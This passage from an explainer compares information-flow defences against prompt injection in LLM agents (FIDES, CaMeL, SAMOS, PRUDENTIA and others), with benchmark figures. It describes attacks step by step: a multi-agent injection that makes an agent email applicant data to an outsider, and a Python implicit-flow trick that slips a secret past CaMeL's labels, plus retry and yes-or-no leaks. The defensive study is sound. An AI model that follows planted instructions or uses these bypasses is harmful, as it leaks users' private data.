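| Tasks completed without an attack | GPT-4o, no defence | GPT-4o, checks without variables | GPT-4o, FIDES | o1, no defence | o1, FIDES |
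| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 82.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 96.2% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 87.6% | 54.3% |
| Simple average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 84.0% | 60.8% |

The paper claims that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than an agent with the same checks but no variables. Its completion rate is 34 percentage points lower than an undefended agent's with GPT-4o, and 23 points lower with o1, an OpenAI model that is better at reasoning. Many of the failures are intentional. In several banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which a system that treats the file as untrusted has to refuse.

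Costa and colleagues did not measure the time and money needed to run FIDES, but they note that each question to the quarantined model adds time and tokens, the units of text that model companies charge for. Microsoft has since made FIDES available as a component of its Agent Framework for developers.

### CaMeL fixes the plan first

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, separates the plan from the data more strictly. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), co-written by one of CaMeL's designers, describes how it works. A planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no tool results. It writes the whole task as a Python program. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks which values each result depends on, and checks the developer's policies before each tool call. A quarantined model handles any step that requires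 reading untrusted text.

For Dana's ticket, the program might look like this in simplified form:

```python
ticket = read_ticket("T-4821")
topic = quarantined_model("Choose: card, refund, other", ticket.text)

if topic == "card":
    record = lookup_customer(ticket.customer_id, include_payment=True)
    send_email(to=record.email, body=f"We charged your {record.card}.")
```

Text planted in a ticket can influence `topic`, so it can determine whether the agent sends this email. It can't add a call or change the recipient, because the program already exists when the agent reads the ticket. If the help desk takes `customer_id` from the login, an attacker's ticket could at most make the agent send the attacker's own card digits to the attacker's own address.

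The disadvantage is that the planning model has to cover every kind of ticket in advance. CaMeL can only choose between the branches it has already written, whereas FIDES can open a variable and change its plan, although this makes its context stricter.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured attacks on MultiAgentDojo, their version of AgentDojo for systems in which one agent delegates work to others. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and in 0.2% when every agent used it. They set no data policies, so the improvement came from CaMeL's fixed plans alone.

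The remaining attacks show how the protection can fail at the boundary between agents. In a demonstration with GPT-5.2, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie on Slack. The attack went as follows:

1. A database agent fetched the applicants' details, together with a planted instruction to email them to an outside address.
2. The coordinator's program put the text into a summary without its planning model ever seeing it.
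3. The program passed the summary to a notification agent as part of a request.
4. The notification agent treated the request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction and wrote a program that also sent the email.

All three agents worked as designed, but the untrusted label got lost when one agent's data became another agent's instructions. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels, with the labels attached to the data. No attack succeeded against this version. It completed fewer tasks, but only modestly fewer with the strongest models.

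A fixed plan can stop an attacker from adding an email, but the attacker may still influence what a planned email contains or where it goes, so CaMeL also needs policies on the data. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and found that turning these policies on halved the number of tasks it completed.

In tests with GPT-4o reported in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task. *ToolFence* (2026), which presents a rival defence, attributes CaMeL's slowness to writing the program, rewriting it after errors and calling the quarantined model.

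Garby and colleagues built an alternative to CaMeL called RANDORI, in which the agent's plans are programs in a small language that labels every value. They used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the language enforces the label rules. With its checks on, RANDORI completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies off, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. This is the strongest of the 2026 results because it combines a proof with a much smaller loss of usefulness. But it covers only one AgentDojo environment, and no proof can show that a developer chose the right labels.

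### SAMOS checks calls at a gateway

FIDES and CaMeL require developers to rebuild the agent. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a Brown University master's thesis (Ntousakis, 2026), presents SAMOS, which instead puts the checks in a gateway between the agent and its MCP servers. SAMOS does not change the model or its context.

Whoever writes or deploys a tool annotates it with two labels, each either high or low. One label is for whether the tool reads confidential data, and the other is for whether it writes to a confidential place. Optional annotations list the network addresses, folders and programs the tool needs. The gateway gives each session a confidentiality level, updates it after every call, and compares it with the next tool's annotations.

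Ntousakis tested the design on the GitHub attack described earlier, in which an issue in a public repository made an agent publish private data. The agent reads the public issues, and the gateway marks the session as low. When the agent then tries to read a private repository, the gateway blocks the call. FIDES would normally allow that read and stop the later step that publishes the data.

Blocking so early is simple, but it would make SAMOS a poor fit for the shop. If the shop marked tickets as low and customer records as high, the agent could never look up a record after reading a ticket. If the shop instead allowed the lookup and blocked low-confidentiality writes afterwards, it would have to classify `send_email` as high or low for all recipients. The same email is harmless if it goes to Dana but a leak if it goes to a stranger, and two levels can't express that difference. SAMOS also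 has no integrity labels, so it can't distinguish a public page that the shop wrote from one that an attacker wrote.

Even in the GitHub case, the same tool reads both public and private files, so its developer would have to make it report which kind it has read or split it into two tools.

The following table compares the three designs. The tests differ too much for the numbers to rank them.

| | FIDES | CaMeL | SAMOS |
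| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parts that must be trustworthy | User, models' configuration, tools and their descriptions | User, planning model, tools, interpreter | Tools, their annotations, gateway |
| Benchmark | AgentDojo | MultiAgentDojo for attacks, AgentDojo banking for policies | None, only the GitHub case |
| Successful attacks without and with the defence | 152 and 0 | 12.9% and 0.2% | Blocked in the one case |
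| Completed tasks | From 84% to 50% (GPT-4o) or 61% (o1) | Halved when data policies are on | Not measured |
| Cost | More model calls, not measured | 2.8 times the input tokens, 2.7 times the output tokens | Manual annotation, running cost not measured |

None of the three stops a malicious tool such as `format_address` from copying data that it is allowed to receive.

### Approvals and who gives them

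The drop in completed tasks under FIDES looks less severe when compared with how agents are used without such a defence, since many products ask the user to approve every consequential call. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that a fair comparison should count those approvals. They built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES in which the model takes the policies into account when planning. The table gives the share of AgentDojo tasks that each agent finished without any human approval, using OpenAI's o3-mini model.

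| Agent | Tasks finished without approval |
| --- | --- |
| No labels, approval for every consequential call | 24.3% |
| Label checks, no variables | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% |

With another model, o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals across all its completed tasks, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but it finished slightly fewer tasks (73.2% versus 75.7%).

On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, between 14.6% and 61.1% of attacks diverted an ordinary agent, depending on the model and the site. None diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks. But WASP's user tasks consist only of posting a comment or voting for a post, which the agent can do without reading untrusted text, unlike answering Dana's question.

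The AgentDojo results also assume that a person rejects every malicious call. Kolluri and colleagues warn that people may approve requests unread if they see too many. Fewer requests should help, but a single careless approval can then do more harm. In their example, a user wants the agent to carry out ten tasks listed in an email, and can either endorse the email once or approve each task separately. If an attacker has added an eleventh task, only the user who approves tasks separately has another chance to notice it.

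If an employee endorses the attacker's ticket under the relaxed policy, the origin check passes and Dana's record leaks, but the strict policy's reader check would still stop the leak. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately gave PRUDENTIA no option to ask for a general release of private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the recipient and the situation.

### How labels spread until little is allowed

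Labels only become stricter as an agent reads more. Suppose an employee lets the agent work through twenty tickets in one context. After reading the first customer's record, the agent may write to that customer. After reading the second, it may write only to people who are allowed to read both records. That leaves only the staff, so the agent can't answer either customer. Researchers call this label creep. The shop can avoid it here by starting a new context for each ticket, but that doesn't work for a task that needs data from many people.

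Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, studied how much a better arrangement of agents can help. They simulated groups of agents, without a language model, on tasks of up to 20 tool calls each. Some calls introduced a sensitive label, and every agent that received labelled data kept the label from then on. They measured the share of calls that introduced the label or ran under it.

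Direct connections between agents kept the labels from spreading, because data that travels through a coordinator labels the coordinator too. With five agents and four sensitive calls, the share was about 5 percentage points higher with a central coordinator than with the best possible arrangement, and about 3 points higher with a ring. Connecting every agent to every other matched the best arrangement, but the number of connections to monitor grows from 10 for five agents to 190 for twenty. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped.

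No arrangement stopped the labels from spreading, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to relax them. Their simulation counts a call under a sensitive label as a loss even if a policy would permit it, so it measures how far labels spread, not how many tasks fail.

One way to relax labels is to work out which inputs affected an output and drop the labels of the others. *Sightline* (2026) tests this on AgentDojo, with a model that reads the inputs and the output. The method removed more unnecessary labels than any of seven alternatives, and none of 34 attack calls got past an integrity policy like that of FIDES. These results are promising, but the method again makes security depend on a model's judgement. *APPA* (2026) points out that if relabelling produces a label that is too permissive, a call can pass a check that it should have failed.

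Developers also have to decide how much text each label should cover. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists this as an open problem, because a model reads its context as one stream that may mix several sources. Labeling each message is practical but coarse, since one ticket can contain both an order number the shop generated and a paragraph an attacker wrote.

### When the labels are wrong

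An origin check works only if the data is labeled correctly. In the worked example, the shop treated account records as trusted, but customers can usually edit the names and delivery instructions in their records. An attacker could use those fields to hold instructions for the agent, and the check would pass because the record is labeled trusted. The shop should mark every field that a customer can edit as untrusted, even if it's stored in the shop's own system.

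Confidentiality labels can be wrong too. Costa and colleagues inferred who could read an email from its sender and recipients, and they note that the email may have been shared more widely. That error doesn't leak data, because it makes the check too strict. A label that lists too many readers would release data to people who shouldn't have it.

A developer can also forget that a call has recipients, such as the owner of a web page or whoever wrote `format_address`. If the shop treats such a call as one that only fetches data, no reader check runs. Costa and colleagues addressed one such leak by blocking emails and other messages that contain untrusted links.

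Labels can also get lost or spread wrongly while the agent runs. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares FIDES with its own tracking system on 400 scenarios, half of which contain a real flow of data from a source to a sink. FIDES missed 92 of the 200 real flows and reported 106 that didn't exist, while the new system missed 13 and falsely reported 16. When data moved between sessions or agents, FIDES missed 25 of 30 flows. The new system's developers designed the scenarios, and many of them fall outside the single-agent setting for which FIDES was built, so the results are better evidence of how FIDES performs in those settings than on ordinary tasks.

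### What a call reveals without sending any data

Suppose the shop's agent asks a warehouse to hold an order whenever a customer's payment fails. The message contains only an order number, which the warehouse is allowed to read. But the warehouse learns from receiving the message that the payment failed.

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that secret data doesn't get copied or transformed into a public message. It doesn't prevent an observer from inferring secrets from which calls the agent makes. Costa and colleagues say that preventing such inferences would essentially require forbidding any call with a public effect after the agent has read something secret, which they consider too restrictive to be useful. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) argues that an agent's ordinary actions on websites can reveal private information in the same way, without breaking any rule about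 the data.

CaMeL tries harder to track this kind of leak. If an email depends directly on a secret condition, its interpreter blocks the email. Garby and colleagues found a way around this, based on a classic example from early research on information flow. In simplified form:

```python
low = True
rich = True
if account.balance > threshold:
    low = False
if low:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email("stranger@example.com", "rich")
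```

If the balance is above the threshold, the first condition sets `low` to false and marks it as secret. The program then skips the line that would change `rich`. CaMeL labels a variable only when it runs an assignment to it, so `rich` stays public and the email goes out. If the balance is lower, `rich` becomes false and no email goes out, so the stranger can tell the two cases apart. An attacker who can only plant text in a ticket would have trouble exploiting this, because the planning model doesn't read the ticket. The danger is greater if the attacker is the user, or if planted text reaches a planning model through another agent.

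A refusal can also leak information, because whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret. CaMeL reruns a program after an error, and Garby and colleagues point out that the labels don't cover this retry loop. One blocked attempt reveals at most one yes-or-no answer about the secret, but a program that can keep retrying could extract all of it.

The short answers that make FIDES more useful carry the same risk. Costa and colleagues let developers exempt yes-or-no answers from the checks because each one contains so little information, though they didn't use this exemption in their tests. The answers to fourteen well-chosen yes-or-no questions would identify the last four digits of Dana's card. A developer who uses the exemption should therefore limit how many answers can leave the application, as well as the length of each.

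These guarantees do not cover timing or message sizes. An internet provider can recognise agents from their encrypted traffic, as in the AgentPrint study, without reading any labelled values.
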